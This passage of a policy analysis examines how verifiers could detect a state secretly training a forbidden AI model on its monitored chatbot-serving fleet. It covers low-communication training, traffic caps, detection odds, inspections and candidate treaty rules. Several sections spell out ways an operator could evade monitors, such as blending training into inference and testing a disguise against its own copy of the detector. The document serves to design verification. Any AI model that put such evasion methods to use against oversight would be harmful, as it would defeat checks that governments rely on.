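Suppose a model has to be ready by a fixed date. Starting earlier gives the run more time, T, but it has to begin with slower chips, cruder methods and a smaller budget. If *g* is the sum of the three growth rates, the amount of training the run achieves is proportional to T × e^(−*g*T), which is largest when T = 1/*g*. Each growth rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly improvement factor, so a threefold improvement each year counts as 1.10.

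| | Today's growth per year | Growth under a restrictive agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Chip speed per dollar | 1.37 times | 1.06 times |
| Efficiency of training methods | 3 times | 1.5 times |
| Spending on training | 3.5 times | 1.03 times |
| Longest worthwhile run | 4.5 months | 2 years |

A restrictive agreement therefore makes slow runs more attractive, because a model that took two years to train would still be competitive when finished. Using 5% of the example fleet, the operator could complete 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP in four and a half months and 2.6 × 10^25 in two years.

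The formula may underestimate how long this operator would let a run continue. The operator's fleet has a fixed size, so faster chips and bigger budgets elsewhere give it no reason to delay the start. If only software progress matters, the limits on run length become 11 months and two and a half years. A 5% slice of the fleet could pass 10^25 FLOP in either period, but would reach at most about a third of 10^26.

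### Training with little communication

Low-communication training avoids the need to exchange gradients at every step. The best-known method, DiLoCo, works in rounds:

1. Every group starts with the same weights.
2. Each group trains separately on its own data for many steps.
3. Each group calculates how far its weights have moved since the round began.
4. The groups average these changes and apply the result to the shared weights.

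Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo's developers trained for up to 500 steps between exchanges of updates with only a small loss of performance. Compressing the updates reduces traffic further. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), participants exchanged updates every 30 steps. Each sent only the largest changes, rounded to two bits each, and saved the remainder to add to later updates. This made each update for the 72-billion-parameter model 146 times smaller, about 2 gigabytes instead of 290.

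*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes "distributed" training, which one organisation coordinates across several sites, from "decentralised" training, in which volunteers contribute chips without central control. A state hiding a run in its own fleet would be doing distributed training, but most of the public evidence on training over slow connections comes from volunteer projects.

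| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 |

Covenant-72B is the largest of these by compute, at almost half of the draft agreement's ceiling. About 20 participants trained it over ordinary internet connections. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on almost twice as much text. Llama 2 did better on some other tests, and the two models' data differed, so the comparison cannot show exactly how much the slow connections reduced performance. Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been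 pleased to use the model in 2023 or 2024.

The last two runs in the table are more recent, and both split one model among many machines so that no participant had to hold all of it. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that training reached about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data centre. The run stopped after roughly two days to save money, so it provides little evidence about the quality of a finished model. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) kept Pluralis-8B training for 40 days on 330 contributed machines, even though machines left the run 607 times. The run was 63% as efficient as training on H100s in one place.

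These projects have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest training runs. Epoch AI still doubts that they will catch up this decade, mainly because volunteers are unlikely to gather enough chips. A state with a national serving fleet would not face that obstacle.

Using many groups also wastes computation. Epoch AI cites experiments in which training with eight groups instead of one reduced model quality as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If the trend continued, 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as ordinary training to produce an equally good model. On the same trend, the example fleet's 1,250 groups of 16 chips would need four times as much. If the operator used 5% of every group's capacity, it would break the 10^24 ceiling after 29 days but need almost four months to match the model from an ordinary run of that size.

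Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because most of the work is generating text. INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI calls the largest decentralised run of this kind, used more than 800 machines to improve a model with 32 billion parameters. The machines generating text used four times as much compute as those updating the weights. They could use a version of the model that was a few updates old, so they didn't have to wait for each new one. On a serving fleet, only the weight updates, the smaller part of such a run, would look unusual.

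### What hidden sites would cost

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman simulated a developer with many secret sites, each too small to require registration under the draft agreement and connected to the internet at 100 megabits per second. Training could last up to two years.

| Ceiling passed (FLOP) | Cost of hardware | Computation left after losses from distribution | Ordinary run that would give an equally good model (FLOP) |
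|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $1.6 million | 80% | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | $31 million | 37% | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | $3.8 billion | 39% | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The simulation multiplies several sources of inefficiency:

useful share = effect of infrequent exchanges × effect of compression × effect of averaging many copies

In the simulated runs, infrequent exchanges waste between 2% and 10% of the computation, and compression wastes about 1%. Averaging usually wastes the most, between 10% and 85%, because copies that learn from different data can improve in incompatible ways. Splitting a model across sites wastes additional computation.

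The last column also accounts for limited memory. Small sites cannot hold the ideal model for a very large run, so the developer must train a smaller one on more text than is efficient. The $3.8 billion project passes California's threshold but produces a model that an ordinary run could match with about a fifth as much compute.

The estimate for 10^24 is fairly well supported because Covenant-72B has already reached almost half that size. The estimate for 10^26 is much less certain. Rahman based the main efficiency factors on experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies, then extrapolated them to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. With more pessimistic assumptions about splitting models across sites, the value of a run on 2,000 sites falls by about half. The simulation also assumes an unlimited supply of good training text.

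Rahman says that the simulated projects would pass the thresholds by wide margins even in six months. But the cheapest project that reaches 10^24 FLOP would do only a quarter of its work in that time, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. It would need roughly four times as much hardware to finish in six months, which would still cost only several million dollars.

### Using a slice of a monitored fleet

A state that used its serving fleet would not have to buy chips or find secret buildings. But the verifier would know where every chip was and could measure what it did. Kryś and colleagues warn that developers might divide a run among several cloud providers to stay below reporting limits, and that the providers would have to share information to detect this. A single verifier watching the whole fleet would already have that information.

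The operator could reserve 1,000 of its 20,000 chips for training, but those chips would not answer any users. The training would be harder to notice if all 20,000 chips kept serving the public and each spent 5% of its time, or 72 minutes a day, on training. Chip sensors have had the most trouble detecting training when it is mixed with a large amount of inference. Five per cent is also less than the 6% error that Dean and Larsen hope auditors could achieve when accounting for a company's computing power.

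Memory would be the operator's first problem. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* that earlier low-communication methods still train the entire model at every site. A group of 16 H100s has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and serving Llama 3.1-405B takes up 810 of them. The remaining 470 gigabytes could hold the usual training state for about 29 billion parameters, but that would leave no room for users' conversations. Training Marin's model would need about 8.6 terabytes, even though only a small part of the model is active for each token.

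Limited memory makes the run less efficient but does not prevent it. With 10^24 FLOP, the operator would ideally train a model with about 91 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens. A 29-billion-parameter model would need 5.7 trillion tokens to use the same compute, about ten times the ideal number per parameter. Judging by Rahman's results for similar ratios, this would waste roughly half the computation. But the smaller model would take less compute to run, and many developers deliberately train on more text than the ideal for that reason. Training software that uses less memory would also leave room for a larger model.

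Losing memory could affect the chatbot more than losing 5% of its computing time. If a long conversation needs 8 gigabytes, 470 gigabytes can hold 58 such conversations. Giving half that space to training would leave room for only 29, and the group would serve far fewer people at busy times. Users might also notice pauses, because processing 100,000 training tokens would occupy the group for nearly three seconds. An operator could avoid both problems by training at night, though a rule requiring it to switch off spare chips when demand is low would make this harder.

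### Would traffic caps stop it?

A slower run can stay under a traffic cap more easily because it has more time to send each update. Covenant-72B trained for more than 110,000 steps, spread over about 3,700 rounds. If a 29-billion-parameter model needed as many rounds and used the same compression, each group would have to send 0.8 gigabytes every 11 minutes to finish in 29 days. This averages 1.2 megabytes per second, well below the suggested cap of 10 megabytes per second per rack. Under Scher and Thiergart's cap of 125 kilobytes per second, the run would take about nine months.

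Receiving updates could be much harder. In Covenant-72B, participants downloaded one another's updates directly, which was practical with about 20 of them. With 1,250 groups, the updates for one round would total about a terabyte, which would take each group more than a day to download at 10 megabytes per second. Combining the updates first would shrink the download, but the combined update would probably compress less well because the groups would have chosen different changes to send. No public run in the table used as many as 1,250 separate copies.

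Rahman's simulation also suggests that a tight enough cap would help. The cost of passing 10^25 FLOP rises from $31 million with connections of 100 megabits (12.5 megabytes) per second to $119 million with 30 megabits and $2.8 billion with 10 megabits. The suggested rack cap is close to 100 megabits per second, and Scher and Thiergart's cap is 1 megabit per second.

Even if a cap didn't stop the updates, it could make them easier to detect. Each group would send about 100 gigabytes of updates a day, but its share of the text would be only 1.6 gigabytes if the whole fleet handled a trillion tokens a day. Sending every output token in its own packet would raise the outgoing traffic to about 32 gigabytes, still only about a third the size of the updates. If network taps recorded all the traffic, the operator would also have to match the updates to declared answers.

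Memory wipes would make the operator reload the hidden model. The weights of a 29-billion-parameter model take up 58 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so reloading them would take about an hour and a half at 10 megabytes per second. At 125 kilobytes per second it would take more than five days, so a daily wipe would stop the run. But combining wipes with such a low bandwidth limit is not yet practical, because current wipes are too slow.

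### Do daily chances of detection add up?

A run that lasts for months gives the verifier many chances to find it. If the verifier has an independent chance *p* of detecting the run each day, the chance of detecting it within *n* days is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The same formula applies to random samples of records.

| Chance of detection each day | Caught within 29 days | Caught within 290 days | Caught within 8 years |
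|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 25% | 95% |
| 1% | 25% | 95% | Almost certain |
| 10% | 95% | Almost certain | Almost certain |

On these figures, even a weak check would make a long run very risky. Rahman also says that longer runs are more likely to be detected, and that this would push operators towards shorter ones. But a shorter run needs more chips at once, which may make it easier to detect. The simulation does not calculate the net effect.

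The formula works only if each day brings an independent chance of detection. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulated test of power meters, 44% of runs using the most effective disguise were caught in the first hour. If every hour had brought an independent 44% chance, only about one run in a million would have gone undetected for the whole day. Instead, 13% did, and watching for longer would have caught hardly any more of them.

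A better formula therefore includes the share of runs, *s*, that a detector cannot see at all:

chance of detection = (1 − *s*) × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*)

If *s* is 13%, the chance of detection never rises above 87%, even after years. A well-prepared operator could improve its odds of escaping detection by testing its disguise on its own copy of the detector and starting the run only if the disguise worked. Each later day of monitoring would repeat a test that the operator already expected to pass. Adding a second detector that measures something else would help more than running the first for extra months, unless the same disguise fooled both.

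Some checks do create a new chance of detection every day, such as inspections of randomly chosen records. Hardware failures also create repeated risks. Rahman cites Meta's record of 419 hardware failures while training Llama 3.1-405B, or about one for every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the 700,000 chip-hours in a 10^24 run would bring about 14 failures, and a 10^25 run about 140. Each could interrupt the disguise or bring in a technician who was not part of the secret. Updates to the chatbot would create similar risks, because a disguise designed for one version might not suit the next.

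The verifier can also keep its old measurements. If researchers later found a way to detect the disguised training, inspectors could apply it to all of them and still catch an operator that had escaped detection for a year. The operator would already have the model by then, but the prospect of later discovery might deter it from starting.

False alarms also accumulate, so the verifier has to combine evidence from many days before accusing anyone. A 29-day run may be too short for that.

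### Which countermeasures would help?

Rahman rates six countermeasures against hidden sites and gives none of them a "high" rating against a state.

| Countermeasure | Effect on companies and other private groups | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Surprise inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Registration of clusters with a lot of memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
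| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

The ratings would be quite different for a slice of a known fleet. A registry with location checks is among the best ways to find hidden sites, but it would not expose this run because every chip would be where it should be. The memory rule would require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory. Rahman estimates that it would raise the cost of a hidden 10^25 run by about half and require five times as many sites for an equally good model. But it would not expose this run either, because the example fleet is already registered.

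Whistleblowers would probably be less useful too. A hidden network needs people to buy, install and repair equipment in many places, and any of them could report it. Rahman suggests paying informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty, as an American programme for financial crime does. In a serving fleet, the existing staff would do most of the buying, installing and repairing without needing to know about the training, so only a small software team might know.

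Traffic limits, by contrast, look much more practical inside a monitored data centre than on the public internet. Rahman rejects general limits on internet speed because they would affect millions of households and a state could easily get around them. Monitoring internet traffic is also weak because the traffic is encrypted and each hidden site needs less than 40 megabits per second, below the average upload speed of an American home. In the example fleet, inspectors could check the cables and limiters directly, and the limits would apply only to the operator's chips.

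Surprise inspections could also work better against a run that is spread thinly. Under their last arms-control treaty, the United States and Russia each allowed the other 18 inspections of nuclear sites a year. At that rate, there would be one or two inspections during a 29-day run and about 14 during a 290-day run. If the operator had reserved 62 of its 1,250 groups for training, inspectors would have to examine the memory of 59 randomly chosen groups to have a 95% chance of finding at least one used for training. If the operator had spread the run across the whole fleet and kept the hidden model in every group, examining any one group would be enough. Inspectors would have to reach the machines before the operator could erase the model, and they would need a way to examine memory without reading users' conversations.

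## Which rules could be verified despite the ambiguity?

When Kimpson tested a monitor on one chip, it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If every chip in the example fleet had such a monitor and the alarms were independent, the verifier would receive:

20,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 2,300 false alarms an hour

One alarm is weak evidence for a rate, and the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 60 to 13,000 an hour. The rate also depends on the monitor's sensitivity. Kimpson tried thresholds meant to flag between 1% and 10% of permitted windows. At the worst threshold, the monitor raised four false alarms on the idle chip, equivalent to about 9,100 an hour across the fleet. No team of inspectors could investigate that many, so the verifier has to combine alarms before acting on them.

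### What an alarm is worth

Most single alarms would be false even with a much better detector, because cheating is rare. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 5% chance that the state will attempt a forbidden run this year, using one of the fleet's 20 blocks of 1,000 chips for 29 days. The chance that a given block is training on a given day is then:

5% × 1/20 × 29/365 ≈ 1 in 5,000

Suppose also that a detector flags a block on half of the days when the block is training and on 1% of the days when it isn't. Each flagged day then multiplies the odds of training by 50.

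| Days in a row on which the detector flags the block | Chance that the block is training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 96% |

A detector that misses half of all training days can still be useful, provided its errors on different days are independent. Each day without a flag roughly halves the odds that a block is being used for training, but over 29 days the detector would flag a training block about 14 times, which is more than enough for a strong case.

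Combining alarms from several chips has a similar effect. The 16 chips that serve one copy of a model would probably all train together. At Kimpson's rate, each has an 11% chance of a false alarm in any hour. If false alarms were independent, at least 12 of the 16 chips in some group in the fleet would give one in the same hour about once in 30 years.

Alarms from the 16 monitors in a group would not be independent, because the group's chips run the same software and handle the same requests. A software update could set off all 16 at once. If this happened to each group once a year, the fleet would produce 1,250 group alarms a year, or more than three a day. The monitors would stay in alarm until inspectors had recorded the new software, so waiting would not help. Kimpson's results suggest that this is a real problem, because comparing against a reference recorded in one session wrongly flagged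 29% of text generation on other days.

The verifier would gain more by combining sensors that fail for different reasons. An update that changes a chip's power draw won't necessarily make it send more data to other groups. If a traffic counter wrongly flagged 1% of the groups whose power monitors had gone off, both sensors would raise the same false alarm about once a month, which is few enough for inspectors to investigate. However, a training run that fitted inside one group might never set off the traffic counter.

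### What each rule asks the verifier to tell apart

If the agreement allows fine-tuning everywhere, inspectors who correctly detect training still have to find out what kind it was. A rule that forbids all training on certain chips makes detection much more useful, because any training on those chips is a violation.

The table compares four possible rules, using three national projects described earlier. The larger SEA-LION v4.8 model took about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, SEA-LION v4 about 8.1 × 10^22 and Apertus about 6.6 × 10^24. The times in the table assume training at 40% of peak speed.

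| Rule | What the verifier must tell apart | SEA-LION v4.8 | SEA-LION v4 | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement's limits on each run | Large runs from small ones | 5 minutes | 2.8 hours | Banned |
| Inference only on clusters of more than 16 chips | Training from serving | 4 days | 5 months | 33 years |
| Fine-tuning only in a watched cluster of 200 chips | Training from serving, except inside that cluster | 8 hours | 12 days | Banned |
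| At most 10% of chip-hours for development | Development from all other work | 50 minutes | 28 hours | 3 months |

**Limits on each run**, which the draft agreement relies on, restrict a state the least if its projects are small. The state can keep its data centres as they are and use the whole fleet for a few hours when it needs to. But the verifier must establish how large each run was and where it began, which it cannot determine from physical measurements. The operator might also present one forbidden run as several lawful ones. With a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, this rule seems unverifiable on a fleet that also does a lot of permitted training. A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP is much more realistic, since a run of that size would take 40% of the fleet's capacity for a year.

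*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that an agreement can also limit computing speed. Inspectors could check such a limit by counting the chips connected for training, without knowing what each job was. At the assumed efficiency, a cluster of 200 chips could perform at most about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, regardless of how the operator described its work.

The AI Futures Project favours an **inference-only** rule for the first stage of an agreement. It is also the first example claim in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) by Amodo, the engineering firm that built the bandwidth limiter and tested memory wipes. The distinction between inference and training has the strongest support from the experiments. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, for instance, reports 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and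 other work on one chip.

How much a state that relies on open models would lose depends on what it wants to do with them. It could serve them without limit and still make small adaptations on the 16-chip clusters that the draft agreement leaves unregistered. The SEA-LION v4.8 run was less efficient than the table assumes, so it would take about 16 days on such a cluster. A project the size of SEA-LION v4 would be very slow.

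The rule would not prevent the fleet from generating synthetic data or reinforcement-learning attempts for a model trained elsewhere. Hidden chips also limit how much stricter checks can achieve. If the state had hidden 20 chips, slowing training on the registered fleet beyond a thousandfold would help little, because the state could then train faster on the hidden chips.

**A watched cluster for fine-tuning.** A rule could confine all training to a watched cluster. Any training on the 19,800 chips outside it would then be a violation, so a detector there would not have to distinguish between kinds of training. Inside the cluster, inspectors would approve each job and repeat random segments of it. They could check that training follows the agreed code and data, which is one of Amodo's example claims. Lucid Computing's design for serving pods implies a similar rule, since it assumes that full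 fine-tuning happens outside the pods.

For a state that depends on open models, this looks like the best compromise. The largest permitted fine-tuning job would take about two weeks, so the cluster could complete 25 of them a year. A forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP would occupy every chip in the cluster for about five months, and no lawful project could make progress in that time. The state would have to keep the cluster physically separate and make its ministries wait their turn to use it. Several small countries could share one cluster, though they might not want to send their medical records abroad.

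The operator could still use a forbidden model to generate the training data, or train slowly in the background on the serving fleet. Checks on the watched cluster would do nothing about background training, so the rule works only if traffic caps, recomputation and chip accounting are effective outside that cluster.

**Limits on development.** Dean and Larsen propose limiting the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Lifland gives a constant 10% cap as an example. The Institute for Progress (IFP) describes a conditional version, in which companies would move computing power from risky research to inference once AI passed an agreed threshold. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by United Nations advisers, lists the amount and allocation of computing power among the things verifiers could check now or soon.

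This rule would hardly affect a state that mostly serves existing models. It would allow Apertus, so it cannot replace a ceiling on individual runs. The 2,000 chips that the example fleet could devote to development would perform 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, 25 times the draft agreement's ceiling. The rule would be more useful for slowing a frontier developer, whose research uses most of its chips.

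Its main weakness is classification. Dean and Larsen warn that companies can mislabel research without meaning to deceive anyone. Staff under pressure to meet a limit may choose the more convenient label. Even the 6% error that Dean and Larsen hope to achieve is large compared with a 10% cap.

### Should inference come first?

The AI Futures Project would verify inference first and training later. In a post dated 1 December 2026, Lui warns against devoting most technical and political effort to inference-only checks. Lui neither dismisses those checks as useless nor recommends going straight to training verification. They disagree about how much work should go into training verification, the harder problem, now.

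There is a good practical case for starting with inference. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, argues that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Inspectors and satellites could check that they stayed off, and better tools would let operators turn them back on. For a state whose clinics depend on an open model, getting that model running again matters much more than training the next version.

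But inference checks alone give that state no way to carry out a large language project, so it might refuse to sign or demand an exemption that weakens the agreement for everyone.

The AI Futures Project's plan includes a second stage that addresses training, but this answers only part of the objection. If most funding goes to inference checks, the tools for the second stage may arrive years late, and governments would then have to extend the ban or let training resume without adequate checks. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) makes the broader point that investing in verification today can shape which agreements are politically possible later. Deploying inference checks first seems right, but developing nothing else would be risky.

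Cankaya objects to relying on totals alone because they reveal too little about individual jobs. Two operators could each report 95% inference when one fleet was answering clinics' questions and the other was generating training data for a secret model. Auditors could use Dean and Larsen's ledger to tell the two apart, but rival states would also need independent evidence of each job.

That evidence is incomplete too. Cankaya and colleagues say that their method of recording network traffic does not address which work the rules should allow, whether declared work complies with them, or whether the operator has undeclared chips. Even a perfect record of every known cluster would not rule out a forbidden run in an unknown one.

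This is why Lifland considers verified disclosure of computing power necessary for nearly every plan less extreme than switching the chips off. Even a rule that makes companies wait before using a new model internally would depend on chip accounting, because auditors would have to know that no unmonitored chip was running the model. They would also have to check that the company was not getting the same help by posing as an outside customer.

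Lifland is clearly right that the verifier needs an inventory of chips. The case for a detailed breakdown of their use is weaker. Under an inference-only rule, the verifier has to know that every chip is serving an approved model, but it doesn't need to know how much of that use is by hospitals and how much by software companies. Lifland grants, at least for the sake of argument, that a delay to training runs might be verifiable without such disclosures.

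He wants them anyway because research continues while training is paused. Developers could accumulate better methods and then make sudden progress when training resumed, or rivals could steal the methods in the meantime. This matters a great deal for a frontier laboratory, but a ministry that downloads its models does little such research, so a treaty could reasonably require a much simpler account from it.

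### What happens after an alarm

The operator could destroy the evidence within minutes, so the verifier should preserve it before asking for an explanation. When several sensors flag the same group of chips, the operator could move the group's users to other chips and leave its memory and logs untouched for inspectors. One group is 0.08% of the example fleet, so three such alarms a day, each idling a group for a day, would take only about a quarter of a per cent of capacity out of service.

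The operator then explains what changed. It might produce the record of a software update, and inspectors could install that update on another group to see whether the same alarm followed. They could also recompute a sample of the original group's recorded answers. Cankaya recommends agreeing in advance on successive levels of disclosure, so that each investigation ends with a finding of either error or deliberate cheating. He cites the mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

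The United States and China may soon have a channel for such questions. In September 2026 the two governments decided to keep discussing AI safety. They also proposed a way to notify each other of AI incidents that endanger national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). The proposal covers incidents, not suspected treaty violations, but officials could use the same channel for both.

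If the explanation fails, the verifier needs a right to look elsewhere. Ansari considers, among other arrangements, an international body with inspection powers, perhaps modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any member of that convention can request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in another member's territory. The inspected state may get only 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country, but it can then keep the inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours. The example fleet could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in 35 hours, before the inspectors got in. An AI agreement would therefore need inspectors living near the largest sites, or records good enough to prove the violation afterwards.

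States may also be reluctant to use the right at all. No member requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A request amounts to a public accusation, and the accuser looks foolish if inspectors find nothing. If random inspections were frequent, inspecting a particular building would be less of an insult.

Amodo expects technical checks to work alongside intelligence, whistleblowers and audits. People can explain who ordered a job and what it was for, which sensors cannot detect. Inspectors might interview the engineers on duty separately and compare their accounts. But the engineers would be accusing the government they live under. The agreement could let inspectors take engineers and their families abroad for interviews, a power that the United Nations Security Council gave its inspectors in Iraq in 2002. Even so, a small, loyal team might reveal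 nothing.

Armed forces would object to much of this. Even meters that record no text could reveal that a military command had become unusually busy, perhaps just before an operation. The simplest concession would be to exempt a fixed number of chips in a separate building. The verifier would have to treat those chips as if they were missing from the registry, so it could exempt only about 80 chips with a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, but almost 8,000 with a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP. The lower ceiling would therefore be unworkable if a military needed thousands of unmonitored chips.

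Companies have other secrets to protect, including their code, their customers' data and how busy each service is. Amodo suggests that the parties agree on a narrow list of claims for outsiders to check and keep everything else confidential. This should satisfy many companies that serve open-weight models, since they have no secret weights to lose, but it will not satisfy a customer who objects to any foreign equipment in the building. *How to Catch a GPU* assesses only technical feasibility, not such legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which could easily decide whether a state signs.

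Someone also has to decide what an unresolved alarm means. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, objects that the plan explains in detail how to make computing power visible to governments but includes no procedures for making decisions. In an agreement between two states, each would judge accusations against itself. Under the plan, the world also enters a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which states could presumably destroy one another's chips. A false alarm could then do far more harm than causing an unnecessary inspection.

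### How ready are the tools?

Nobody could install a complete system today. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by authors from both countries and elsewhere, discusses approaches based on oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure. It concludes that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need further research, testing and work with governments and industry.

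Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on one rack of H200s. It is also working on power analysis and memory wipes. *Fides*, an open-source test version of the network tap, cites Amodo's assessment of the 17 engineering projects that the wider design requires. Four were active, six had not started and seven were not on track. Amodo graded memory wipes as uncertain. Eleven of the projects include software-only work, which is the part *Fides* attempts.

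Lucid Computing has put monitoring equipment on racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. This is better than letting developers choose the disguises used to test their own detectors, as happened in most of the 2026 experiments.

The field is small but moving quickly. Just over 100 researchers and engineers attended a May 2026 workshop on producing trustworthy evidence about AI systems (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026). Cankaya has already called his draft design outdated because he underestimated how soon zero-knowledge proofs, which could replace the sealed facility, would be practical. He also sees promise in ways of recording evidence that are less intrusive than network taps.

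Political interest has grown too. IFP reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies have called for the United States to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

A useful step would be for two states to run a joint trial on a working chatbot service, using equipment from both sides, and measure how often the equipment raises false alarms. Amodo cites a similar effort, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

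The trial would have to be much larger than any so far. To be 95% confident that the example fleet would produce no more than one false alarm a day, researchers would need to run about 60,000 chip-days of permitted work (1,000 chips for two months) without a false alarm. Kimpson's day-long test included 28 minutes of serving on one chip.
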